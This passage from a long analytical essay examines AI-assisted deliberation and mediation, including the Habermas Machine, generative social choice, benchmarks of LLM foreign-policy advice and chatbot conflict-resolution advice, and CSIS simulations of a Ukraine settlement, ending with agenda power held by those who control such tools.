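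The shift doesn't always favour the side that starts ahead. In spring 2023 the team held an online citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't move. Tessler said at a 2025 event, described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), that deeply entrenched issues had remained largely unaffected.

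An official who uses such a machine to find out what the public thinks should be careful with these results. After the assembly, 51% was an accurate figure for the participants, but 39% was probably the better estimate for the rest of the country.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the philosophy and ethics of technology, accepts the statistics but doubts that the process counts as deliberation. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, he imagines citizens isolated in pods who make policy by talking only to the machine. He thinks people come to understand each other's values through arguments and emotional reactions, so a system that removes these also removes much of the benefit. He points out that the experiments measured whether people endorsed a statement but not whether they came to trust or respect each other. He also worries that people who think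 the machine is neutral will be less critical of its statements.

Others object to the goal of reaching agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overrates agreement, confines participation to a private space and limits people to producing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that the machine departs from Habermas's theory, because he did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. On this view, people must be able to trace how the machine used their contributions, and to challenge and change it, even when its approval rating is high.

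Tessler, Evans and colleagues answer some of these points and concede others. They define common ground as claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, without necessarily believing them. A group statement could record that the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y, which would set the agenda for a later debate. They also argue that writing in private protects people from social pressure and makes it easier to admit an unpopular view, and that the output is only a proposal, which people can criticise or reject. They accept that the format loses much of the trust and empathy of a meeting in person, and say nobody yet knows how much this affects whether people stick to what they agreed. At the GovLab event, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative".

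The reply about disagreement is good in principle, and acting on it would take little more than a new instruction to the drafting model. But the experiments trained and tested the machine on how strongly people endorsed its statements, not on how clearly they set out disagreement. A statement that did so might be more useful to a government and still lose the simulated election to a blander one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such systems by the quality of the deliberation instead of by user satisfaction, and developing ways to represent different views without forcing a false consensus.

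Blandness is likely to get worse in large groups, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge. To address this, they propose dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements ten at a time, and then combining the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over one huge summary.

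But the risk to minorities also builds up from level to level. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 residents hold a minority view and are spread evenly, three to a table. Their view survives to the end if the statements at each level give it proportional weight. But if every table leaves it out, it is missing from all 100 statements and the later rounds cannot recover it. If the same 300 people had sat together at 30 tables, they would have written 30 of the 100 statements. DeepMind tested only groups of up to five, so we can't tell from its results which outcome is more likely.

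### Several statements instead of one

The choice between M and C arises only because the group has to end up with a single text. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, instead look for a small set of statements that represents different groups in proportion to their size. For 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people, and the method works as follows:

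1. Ask an LLM for a statement that some 20 people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. Predict everybody's rating of it, and assign it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings.
3. Set those 20 aside and repeat with the remaining 80, then 60, and so on.

If each of the five people in the earlier example stood for 20 people, 60 would prefer M and 40 would prefer N. The method would then produce three statements on M's side and two on N's, and might not include the compromise C. The method is therefore good at showing a government how opinion divides, but it doesn't produce an agreement, so a government that has to decide would still need to choose between M and N.

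Fish and her co-authors prove that, under this method, a group that is large enough and agrees closely enough can't be ignored. Specifically, with n people and k statements, for any group of at least n/k people, there is no other possible statement that all of them would rate at or above some level while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

Here "large enough" means 20 people out of 100. The guarantee does not cover a group of 15 people who agree on everything, though it would if the set had seven statements. Whoever picks the number of statements therefore also decides how large a minority must be to be protected.

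Weaker guarantees can also mislead. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) shows that when a platform must pick seven opinions, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy a standard called justified representation, leaving the other five unconstrained. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up to the earlier paper, give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would satisfy a weak standard but give the minority too much space, so a reader would think the group was evenly split. Their own standard gives the nine people's opinion nine-tenths of the text.

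The original guarantee assumes that the LLM always finds the best of all possible statements and correctly predicts how each person would rate it. Fish and colleagues tested the second assumption with GPT-4o on opinions about abortion. Its predictions differed from people's real ratings by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

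That is accurate enough to be useful, but Boehmer and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds once the answers are imperfect. They prove a weaker version that declines gradually as the errors grow. Under it, a group needs to be larger, or to have a better alternative statement, before it has a claim. This is a real improvement, but we can't know how much protection remains in a particular case without measuring the LLM's errors there.

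The method did well in a trial. Fish and colleagues collected the views of 100 Americans on abortion and produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

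Giving GPT-4o all the answers and asking for five statements did almost as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three who felt less than "well" represented. The elaborate method seems to have helped a little, mostly by leaving fewer people out. Its bigger advantage may be that people can check it. Fish and her co-authors suggest that in high-stakes cases, participants should vote on the five statements alongside statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the set only if these real votes, rather than predicted ones, showed that no large group preferred one of the participants' statements in the way the guarantee forbids.

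### Do AI summaries leave out minority views?

Most governments that use AI in a consultation will just ask an LLM to summarize the comments, which is much simpler than using either of these systems. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of 18 LLMs on this task. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They asked each person whether their view differed from most Americans' views, then scored how well each summary captured each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

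All 18 LLMs represented self-described minority opinions worse than other opinions. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. For randomly chosen opinions, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the result.

The two definitions picked out almost entirely different people. Some people who felt they were in a minority had written fairly ordinary comments, such as that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. Some people who wrote unusual comments didn't know they were unusual, including one who used AI to help ferment kombucha.

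These gaps are consistent but small, and there are reasons to interpret them cautiously. The scores came from a model that was trained on human ratings but correlated with human judgements at only about 0.48. The test compared LLMs only with one another, and human summarisers might leave out just as much. We should also expect some gap in a fair summary, because a view held by one person in ten should take up less space than a view held by nine. Someone who mentioned a minor personal detail probably wouldn't mind if a national summary left it out.

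The average score can also hide important omissions. A gap of 0.03 could mean that a summary covers every unusual comment slightly less well, or that it covers most of them fully and drops a few. If one of the dropped comments came from the only wheelchair user to respond to a consultation on a new station, the loss would be serious, but the average would barely change. Summaries improved as the LLMs received more opinions, up to about 100, then stopped improving. Beyond that point, a larger consultation gives people more chances to raise a rare problem but doesn't make the summary better at reporting it.

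### Why talks between states are different

Tessler and colleagues list diplomatic negotiations and conflict resolution among the possible uses of the Habermas Machine. Suppose the five participants in the earlier example are states negotiating a fishing treaty, and each would rather walk away than sign the draft it ranks last. Even if every prediction is correct, M still wins the election by 3 to 2, and there is no treaty because the two states that ranked M last leave.

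A citizens' group can adopt a statement that two members dislike, but a state isn't bound by a treaty it refuses to sign. The only draft all five might sign is C, and only if C is worth more to each of them than its reservation value. In this case the faulty prediction would have produced the better draft. An AI mediator for states would need to predict what each party could accept, which a majority vote doesn't measure.

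States are also unequal, but the simulated election by design gives every participant one vote. That is fair among citizens. But if one of the five states catches most of the fish, a treaty without it is nearly worthless, and its negotiators know this. Giving that state more votes would make the result more realistic but would also build the existing inequality into the draft, much as Negishi weights do in climate models.

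It is also unclear whether AI would help weaker parties speak up. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI presented dissenting views to groups of senior and junior members. Senior members noticed that the AI's messages shifted with the group's consensus, which made the messages less credible. The paper concludes that speaking anonymously through AI may even weaken a minority's control over its own argument. A small state that lets AI phrase its objection would run the same risk.

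The participants in DeepMind's experiments also spoke only for themselves. A citizen is free to change her mind about prisons after reading a group statement, but a delegate who moves towards the group may stop representing the government that sent her. The parliament that has to ratify the treaty hasn't been through the same process. The eight-point rise in agreement looks like a success among citizens, but the same shift among five delegates could produce a text that none of their governments will accept. Delegates also have instructions to follow and reasons to hide what they would settle for, so the opinions they give the mediator would be less sincere than a volunteer's.

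Tessler, Evans and colleagues are more cautious about this use than the original paper was. They call multilateral negotiation over a text a more speculative application and say all the parties would first have to agree to it. They suggest that negotiators might use AI mediation only in a first phase and leave the details of high-stakes agreements to existing practice.

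## Can AI read the interests of states and armed groups that hide them?

A delegate can often get a better deal by hiding what her country would settle for, which makes her much harder to model than a citizen answering a survey. Suppose two countries share a river. Country A needs at least 40% of the water, and country B can concede at most 55%, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 40% and 55% to no deal. Neither has told anyone its limit, and in public A demands 70% and B offers 20%.

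An AI mediator that proposes the midpoint would suggest 45%, and both would accept. But A may work out how the mediator does its sums and raise its demand:

| A demands | B offers | AI proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 45% | Both accept |
| 85% | 20% | 52.5% | Both accept, and A gets 7.5 points more |
| 95% | 20% | 57.5% | B refuses |

Either side can get a better proposal from the tool by exaggerating, but the deal can fail if both do. If A demands 70% and B offers nothing, the tool proposes 35%, which A can't accept.

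It might seem that A should demand 90%, which would get it exactly 55%. But A doesn't know B's limit. Suppose that, as far as A can tell, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%. If the AI proposes that A get s per cent, A gains s − 40 points, and the chance that B accepts is (80 − s) ÷ 40. On average A can therefore expect to gain:

(s − 40) × (80 − s) ÷ 40

This is highest when s is 60, and A has to demand the whole river to get that proposal. B then refuses it because B can't go above 55%. A made a sensible bet at even odds, but both countries lost a deal they wanted.

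The developers could train the AI on past negotiations so that it learns how much countries usually exaggerate. But if it learns to take 25 points off A's demands, A can cancel the correction by adding another 25 points once its advisers hear about it.

### Why a better model can't guarantee a deal

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. They wrote about a buyer and a seller haggling over a single object, but the river has the same structure, with A's share as the price. According to their theorem, no procedure can guarantee a deal every time one would benefit both sides, if these conditions hold:

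- Each side knows its own limit but only the range in which the other's could lie, and one side's limit gives no clue to the other's.
- The ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether a deal is possible.
- Each side tries to get as much as it can on average, and is free to walk away.
- No outsider contributes money or water.

The theorem covers every procedure, including any an AI might run, however well its developers train it. A mediator can get honest answers only by rewarding honesty. A has to get a decent share even if it admits it needs little, and B has to keep a decent share even if it admits it could concede a lot. When the least A will accept is close to the most B will give up, there isn't enough water between those limits to reward both.

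We can calculate the loss in a simple case. Suppose both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Each country secretly writes down a figure for A's share, and if A's figure is no higher than B's, they settle at the midpoint. In the standard solution, where each country makes its best reply to the other, they write:

A's figure = ⅔ × A's limit + 25
B's figure = ⅔ × B's limit + 8⅓

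If A's limit is 40% and B's is 55%, A writes 51.7% and B writes 45%, so there is no deal. In general, they agree only if B's limit is at least 25 points above A's. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure produces larger average gains in this case. But this procedure captures about 84% of the gains that complete honesty would bring, so good mediation can still achieve a lot despite the theorem.

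The theorem's conditions also suggest ways to avoid its result. If everyone knew that A never needs more than 45% and B can always spare 50%, a mediator could propose 47% without asking either country. A foreign donor could pay for a reservoir, which would give the two countries more water to divide. An AI could help a great deal if it learned the limits from evidence that is hard to fake, such as satellite images of A's irrigated fields, which it could use to estimate A's needs. A's limit would then no longer be private, and the theorem wouldn't apply. How much an AI can help therefore depends largely on what evidence exists about a state or an armed group, apart from what it tells the mediator.

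### What the public record leaves out

Much of the public record consists of statements made for effect. *Adversary at the table* (2026), a study of negotiating with Russia by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes Vladimir Putin using talks with Donald Trump to give an impression of progress while avoiding any agreement that would require Russian concessions. He flattered Trump and held out economic prospects such as joint development of the Arctic. An LLM that took hopeful statements from such talks as evidence of Russian flexibility would make the mistake that, on this account, Putin wanted others to make.

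Closed governments also publish less. Stefan Heumann, of a Berlin think tank, says in a 2025 report by NPR, the American public radio network, that AI won't solve the intelligence problem posed by societies like Russia and North Korea. Andrew Reddie, who runs a security research lab at Berkeley, adds that America's adversaries have a significant advantage because the United States publishes so much and they don't. This is a problem for a mediator meant to be neutral. Suppose an AI correctly learns from B's open parliamentary debates that B can concede at most 55%, while A publishes only its demand for 70%. The AI might reasonably propose 55%, and B would gain nothing from the deal because it was more open.

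Even an accurate reading of a leader's limit may not be enough, because leaders depend on other people. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, a report on AI and the war in Ukraine, reviews research on how wars end. One common theory treats war as bargaining, in which each side gradually learns from the fighting how strong the other is. But domestic coalitions affect which deals a leader can sign, and "spoilers" may sabotage a deal that threatens their interests. A's president might accept 42% of the river while the farmers' party in her coalition insists on 50%. An AI that averages the two and puts A's limit at 46% would misstate both positions. Armed groups can be even harder to read, since a commander who dislikes the terms may keep fighting.

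Some people are not invited to negotiations at all. According to the same review, durable agreements often include civil society, such as local religious organisations and human rights groups. But a fishing village that depends on the river may never have issued a statement, so an LLM that works from official documents and the news will know little about it.

Opinion polls can fill part of this gap. In *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to find arguments about eight possible clauses of an Israeli–Palestinian agreement in reports of nationally representative polls, and checked every argument against its source by hand. An argument endorsed by 69% of a population got a starting strength of 0.69, and the method used these strengths to rank possible agreements. This is much cheaper than fieldwork, and it gives some weight to people who will never take part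 in the negotiations. A mediator could use it to learn that the public would reject a draft. But a poll doesn't measure what a government or an armed group would sign, and leaders can be more or less flexible than the people they claim to represent.

### Tests with a known answer

To test whether an AI can read hidden interests, a researcher has to know what those interests are. Governments won't reveal theirs, so researchers assign interests to real or simulated people instead.

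*SoCRATES* (2026), a benchmark for AI mediators, gives each simulated party 100 points, divided among the disputed topics according to how much the party cares about each. It instructs the parties to pursue their highest-scoring topics without stating their priorities directly. Because the researchers set the points, they know what the mediator should find out. This seems like the right kind of test, although an LLM asked to be discreet is probably much easier to read than an experienced foreign ministry.

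*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares LLMs with novice human mediators in a dispute between a buyer and a seller. Both could see the preferences that the disputants had entered, so the experiment tests what a mediator does with interests it already knows. A human mediator whom both sides trust may learn a lot in private. But the mediators at the CSIS workshop described earlier were worried about confidentiality, and a state has even less reason to confide in software that another country may have built.

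### Different advice for different countries

The largest test of how LLMs approach foreign policy covers what they think a state should do, not what it secretly wants. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a joint project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had experts write 400 scenarios. A quarter are about escalation, and the rest are about intervention, cooperation and alliances.

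In one scenario, country A declares a border treaty void. Country B considers the border settled, the disputed area contains important natural resources, and A's analysts think A could at least match B's forces there. The LLM has to advise A either to accept B's position or to send troops into the area quickly. The researchers replaced A and B with real pairs of countries, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and Mexico, which turned the 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions. Since some scenarios had far more versions than others, the researchers averaged the answers within each scenario before combining them.

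The seven LLMs gave quite different advice on escalation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained, while Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force much more often. NPR reported that the restrained models did so in under 17% of scenarios and the most aggressive in up to 45%. A mediation team could therefore get a different picture of a crisis just by switching supplier. In the other three areas, the differences between models weren't statistically significant.

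The advice also depended on which country was asking. When the only choices were force or no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 and the small Llama model recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. In *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report the same pattern in all eight models of a slightly larger test, where France also received the more escalatory advice.

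Some of this could have come from giving different countries different scenarios. Jensen and colleagues checked by using only scenarios common to the five main countries, and got mostly the same results. They suggest that the models may be responding to each country's type of government, or to how the training data describes it, but they draw no strong conclusion. Safety training may also make an LLM reluctant to recommend force to a government it associates with aggression.

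A mediator could mistake an LLM's advice for a prediction. Suppose an LLM plays Russia in a simulated negotiation and chooses the actions it would recommend to Russia. If it has the tilt in this benchmark, simulated Russia will be more restrained than simulated Britain in the same position. A mediator might conclude that Russia would accept a ceasefire when the LLM has only recommended one. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, and an LLM told to imitate a leader may behave differently from one told to advise a country.

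Jensen and colleagues stress that their benchmark has no correct answers. They can show that Qwen2 recommends force more often than GPT-4o, but not which of them is closer to good policy or to what governments do. They suggest giving the same scenarios to foreign policy professionals for comparison. The results also depend on which options the models are given. Gemini often recommended force when it had two options, but usually switched to threatening force when that was added as a third.

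The questions were also only in English, and almost all were about states, so they provide very little evidence of how an LLM would handle a militia. The models date from 2024, and Jensen and colleagues kept most of the questions private because they planned to rerun the test on newer ones. The published conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), adds DeepSeek V3, which was also among the more escalatory models. But DeepSeek V3 dates from 2024 too, so the tilt may be larger, smaller or absent in the models diplomats use now.

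### Advice without questions

A human mediator often learns what people want by asking them. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peace organisation based in Spain, found that chatbots rarely did this. Bussemaker and Freeman (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, gave six free chatbots three cases based on IFIT's own work:

- A Jesuit priest in the Mexican state of Michoacán wants to open a quiet dialogue with a local drug cartel, and asks how to make first contact and whether to tell the authorities.
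- A teacher in Darfur belongs to one of Sudan's grassroots resistance committees. He opposes both the army and its paramilitary rival, and has experience of protest but not of negotiation.
- A moderate Kurd in the Syrian city of Aleppo is taking part in a dialogue in a divided, post-conflict setting.

IFIT staff scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They used ten criteria, including whether the chatbot checked the facts and the user's goals before giving advice, warned of risks, and recommended looking at the conflict from the other side's perspective. On each criterion, a "strong yes" earned 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5, so totals could range from −50 to 100. IFIT treats 50, the score for a "yes" on every criterion, as a pass.

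The average in 2025 was 26.7. The chatbots scored 0.2 out of 10 for checking the context and 0.1 for checking the user's goals. They would give the priest long advice on approaching a cartel without first asking which cartel it was or what he hoped to achieve. They did better at respecting local leadership, scoring 5.7.

A year later, IFIT tested the same six chatbots on the same cases. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) gives these results:

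| Chatbot | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

Five of the six chatbots improved, but none passed. Gemini fell from first place to fifth, so the 2025 ranking would have been a poor guide for a mediator choosing a chatbot in 2026.

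Better instructions raised chatbots' scores more than a year of development did. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) describes starting the chat with a paragraph that told the chatbot to ask questions, disclose risks and consider alternatives to negotiation. The average score rose by 17.3 points. ChatGPT reached 59.7 and DeepSeek 50.3, which were both passing scores. The score for checking the context rose from 0.2 to 4.7.

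IFIT drew the added paragraph from its own scoring criteria, so it told the chatbots to do things that would raise their scores. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the chatbots understand conflict. But the result is useful to a mediator who wants a chatbot that asks questions first, because it shows that telling it to do so often works.

The follow-up was also small, with only twelve answers, two per chatbot, according to IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*. IFIT compared their average with a baseline from all three cases. The Mexican case had scored higher than the other two, so the comparison slightly understates or overstates the gain, depending on which case IFIT left out of the follow-up. Using the published averages for each case, I estimate a like-for-like gain of between 15 and 20 points, so this problem doesn't change the conclusion much.

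The original method has some larger problems. IFIT judged only the first answer to each case, when real users would normally reply and correct misunderstandings. Bussemaker and Freeman defend this by pointing out that first answers averaged 638 words and already contained plenty of advice. All the questions were in English. In 2025, Gemini and Grok scored highest and always wrote the longest answers, while DeepSeek and Claude scored lowest and always wrote the shortest. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy the ten criteria, but the priest had asked the chatbots to be concise.

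IFIT also didn't give human advisers the same test, so we don't know how many would pass. The criteria measure whether advice follows good practice, not whether it is accurate. A chatbot could get full marks for telling the priest to consider the cartel's perspective and still be wrong about what the cartel wants.

### Simulating a settlement in Ukraine

The most detailed attempts to model what warring states would accept have been about the war in Ukraine. CSIS's Futures Lab has made at least three, which identify the parties' interests in different ways.

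For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, the lab gave an LLM the texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. The LLM looked up relevant passages in these documents before it wrote each answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers first asked what past agreements had in common, then what mattered in Ukraine and what could block a deal. Finally they asked for three draft settlements:

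- The minimal draft had an immediate ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal, with no security guarantees or international monitoring.
- The moderate draft added a buffer zone, monitors and a non-aggression pact. Ukraine would become neutral and recover some of its lost land but not all.
- The comprehensive draft had Russia leave all disputed territory and recognise Ukraine's sovereignty over it. It also included a mutual defence pact between Russia and Ukraine.

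Ukraine seems very unlikely to accept a defence pact with the country that invaded it. The LLM may have taken the idea from agreements that ended other kinds of conflict, where former enemies had to share an army or a state. Even the minimal draft seems to have misjudged Russia, because experts CSIS surveyed thought the most likely outcome was a freeze along the front line, without a full Russian withdrawal.

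The researchers then asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, much as the Russian envoy Dmitriev has described doing for his own side. The new draft dropped the pact and left Ukraine free to join NATO later, but also committed the country to staying non-aligned. CSIS points out the contradiction and warns that without precise instructions, an LLM may default to compromises that suit neither Ukraine nor the United States.

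The lab's interactive simulator relies on human judgement instead. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* explains that policy specialists, and some people close to the negotiations, rated 20 possible terms for Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. They scored from 0 to 10 how well each term served that party's interests and how willing the party was to compromise. The simulator also gives each party a minimum score, an estimate of its reservation value, below which it would probably abandon the talks. If the estimate for Russia is 4 and the real minimum is 6, the simulator will show a package that scores 5 for Russia as acceptable when Russia would reject it.

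Asking people close to the talks is better than relying on news articles, and it is as close as the project gets to the negotiators. But those people may have reasons to slant their answers. The simulator also treats the EU and Britain as a single party and has no separate score for people living in the occupied territories.

In the third project, GPT-4o-mini played the national leaders. CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* describes how the lab gave the model news articles from several countries, asked it each survey question 1,000 times and averaged the answers. The simulated Russian leadership was far less flexible about Ukrainian rearmament than most human experts expected, and treated Western access to Ukraine's natural resources as close to a red line. The simulated Ukrainian side refused anything that would legitimise Russian control of territory. The experts'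 and the model's answers both ruled out NATO membership for Ukraine for now and opposed formal Ukrainian recognition of Russia's occupation.

Asking GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times makes its averages look more reliable than they are. If its answers varied by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, 1,000 repetitions would pin down its average to within about 0.1. That precision applies only to the model's answers, and Putin answered none of the questions. The model's agreement with experts isn't independent confirmation either, because the experts presumably read much of the same news. When the model and the experts disagreed, CSIS couldn't tell which was right, because it compared the simulated leaders only with experts, not with the real leaders or their negotiators.

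There is no settlement yet to compare the simulations with. *Russia–Ukraine Peace & Stability* (Taylor, 2026) reports that American envoys met Putin and then Volodymyr Zelenskyy in early September 2026, with no announced breakthrough on territory or security. Even a signed treaty would be only a partial test, because it would show that each side preferred those terms to continued war, but not how much more either would have conceded.

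Taylor, a retired defence analyst, instead used GPT to help draft the materials for a negotiation game in a few hours. Human players decide what each government accepts. Six teams negotiate over twelve issues, including sanctions, prisoners and Black Sea shipping. A central rule is that no argument can override another team's voluntary political decision. China's team can offer Ukraine an incentive to concede something, for example, but only Ukraine's team can accept. Dice rolls determine what governments can't control, such as whether private investment follows a reconstruction deal. The players still have to guess what Moscow or Kyiv would do, but they can bluff, change their minds and explain their decisions afterwards.

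### The case for using AI anyway

AI can still be useful to a mediator. Zia and Waks (2025), in *Rethinking Diplomatic Negotiations in the Age of AI*, summarise supporters' argument that AI can process far more records and simulate many more scenarios than a human team, helping negotiators avoid blind spots and serious miscalculations. They give the example of climate talks, where negotiators have begun to use machine learning to project the global consequences of national pledges to cut emissions. This use is promising partly because it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone is hiding.

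People struggle with the number of possible deals. CSIS's simulator has 20 terms, and if a draft can include or omit each one independently, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible packages. Many would make no sense, but a human team could consider only a tiny fraction of the rest. Software can search every package and find a combination that nobody had thought of.

Speed matters too. Mark Freeman, the IFIT director who co-wrote the critical chatbot study, says in NPR's report that negotiation often has very little time to help, because a conflict becomes entrenched once a lot of blood has been shed. He favours quick framework agreements that leave the details for later, and thinks AI could speed them up further. A mediator who receives an AI summary of 333 past agreements can use it the next day, while a careful human review might take months.

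AI systems can read documents quickly and still misinterpret them. The CSIS lab once asked an AI system about "deterrence in the Arctic", meaning the use of military power to discourage Russia or China, and the system speculated about arresting indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Jensen thinks training on treaties and diplomatic cables would fix this. The LLM in the Ukraine study made a subtler mistake. It reported that peace agreements had come to emphasise human rights more over time, which matches research on the 1990s and 2000s but leaves out the growing pessimism since 2010 about putting such terms into peace deals. The researchers noticed the omission because they knew the field, but a mediator who used the summary because she had no time to read the agreements might miss it.

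AI seems most useful when it searches for options and people estimate what each side will accept. Those estimates should be ranges. Suppose advisers think the minimum A needs is 35–45% of the river and the most B can concede is 50–60%. Any proposal that gives A between 45% and 50% would then work wherever the true limits fall within those ranges, and the mediator needn't rely on either side's public demands. If the ranges overlapped, no proposal would be certain to work, and the mediator would need to talk to both countries again.

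## What influence does control of the tool give?

With accurate information about both countries' limits in the river dispute, an AI mediator could get them to sign almost any deal that gives A between 40% and 55% of the water. B gets nearly all the benefit of the deal if the mediator proposes 41%, and A does if it proposes 54%. In either case, the mediator describes both countries accurately and leaves them better off than they would be with no deal. But whoever tells the mediator which of these shares to propose decides which country gets 13% of the river's water.

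This problem grows as the tool becomes more accurate, unlike the errors described so far. A system that misjudged both limits would be little help to someone who wanted to favour A.

### Who makes which choice

Control is usually divided. The developer trains the underlying model and decides how it behaves by default. The commissioner, such as a ministry or the UN, has the tool built and decides what it is for. The user types in the questions and acts on the answers. When CSIS simulated the leaders in the Ukraine war, OpenAI was the developer, CSIS was the commissioner, and any negotiator who relied on the results would have been the user. In the river talks, they would make different choices:

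| Choice | Who usually makes it | How it could tilt the talks |
|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves by default | Developer | It advises one country to be more cautious than the other |
| Which scenarios to run | Commissioner | Simulating only dry years makes B's concessions look more costly |
| Whom to model | Commissioner | If the model has no fishing village, no proposal allows for its needs |
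| What to publish | Commissioner | The public sees only the run where the deal looks fair |
| Which text comes first | Commissioner or user | Talks start from 54% instead of 41% |
| Who can read confidential inputs | Developer and commissioner | A learns that B can give up 55% and refuses to take less |

A UN envoy might mediate fairly between countries A and B while using a model from a company based in A. B would then have to trust the company as well as the envoy, though it has probably dealt only with the envoy.

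### The only offer on the table

Agenda power is political scientists' term for the power to decide what others vote on. The standard account is Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They had in mind places where an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending reverts to a level set by law.

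On a scale from 0 to 100, suppose that level is 20, the deciding voter wants 50 and the superintendent wants 90. The deciding voter is the one in the middle, whose vote settles the result. If she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, she judges each budget by its distance from 50. The fallback of 20 is 30 points away, so she will accept any budget less than 30 points above her ideal:

highest budget that passes = 2 × 50 − 20 = 80

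The superintendent can therefore pass almost 80. The voter would much prefer 50, but nobody has offered it to her.

The same formula shows how much depends on the fallback:

| Spending if voters say no | Highest budget she accepts | What the superintendent gets |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 0 | 100 | 90, his ideal |

Romer and Rosenthal point out that a worse fallback makes the superintendent's threat stronger. Voters who want 50 can therefore be better off if the superintendent is allowed to spend 40 without asking them, because he can then get them to approve at most 60 instead of 80. In Oregon at the time, a district's fallback was based on what it had spent in 1916, plus 6% a year. If the model is right, a district that spent less in 1916 could have a larger school budget than another district with identical voters.

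A policy simulation can also change what voters think the fallback is. Suppose the superintendent publishes a simulation in which a "no" vote leads to spending of 5 instead of 20. If the voter believes it, she will accept up to 95, and he can get the 90 he wants. He can do this without misstating anyone's preferences, by choosing a pessimistic scenario for what happens if the proposal fails.

### What a good simulation adds

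Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the superintendent knows what voters want. In practice he has to guess, and his uncertainty protects the voter.

Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to want 40 or 50, so the highest budget she would accept is either 60 or 80. A proposal of 60 is sure to pass and gains him 40 points over the fallback, while a proposal of 80 gains him 60 points but passes only half the time, for an average of 30, so he proposes 60. Then he buys an accurate simulation, which shows that she wants 50, and he proposes 80 instead. She ends up 30 points from her ideal rather than 10, which is no better for her than the fallback, so the simulation's accuracy has eliminated her entire gain from the vote.

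An accurate simulation doesn't always hurt her. If he thought she wanted either 30 or 50, he would risk proposing 80, and the vote would fail if she wanted 30. With a simulation showing that she wanted 30, he could propose 40 instead. She would accept it, although she likes 40 no more than 20.

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that uncertainty can help the voter even more. A proposer who doesn't know which proposals she would reject may do best to offer her a choice. If he thinks she probably wants little change, he might let her pick any budget up to 90, and she would pick 50. Once he has learned her limit from a simulation, he has no reason to offer the choice.

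But a bad simulation can hurt its owner. If it wrongly puts her ideal at 55, he proposes 90, she votes no, and he is left with 20. So whoever controls a simulation has a strong reason to fix errors about people whose agreement he needs, but much less reason to fix errors about a small minority whose votes won't change the result.

### Choosing what not to find out

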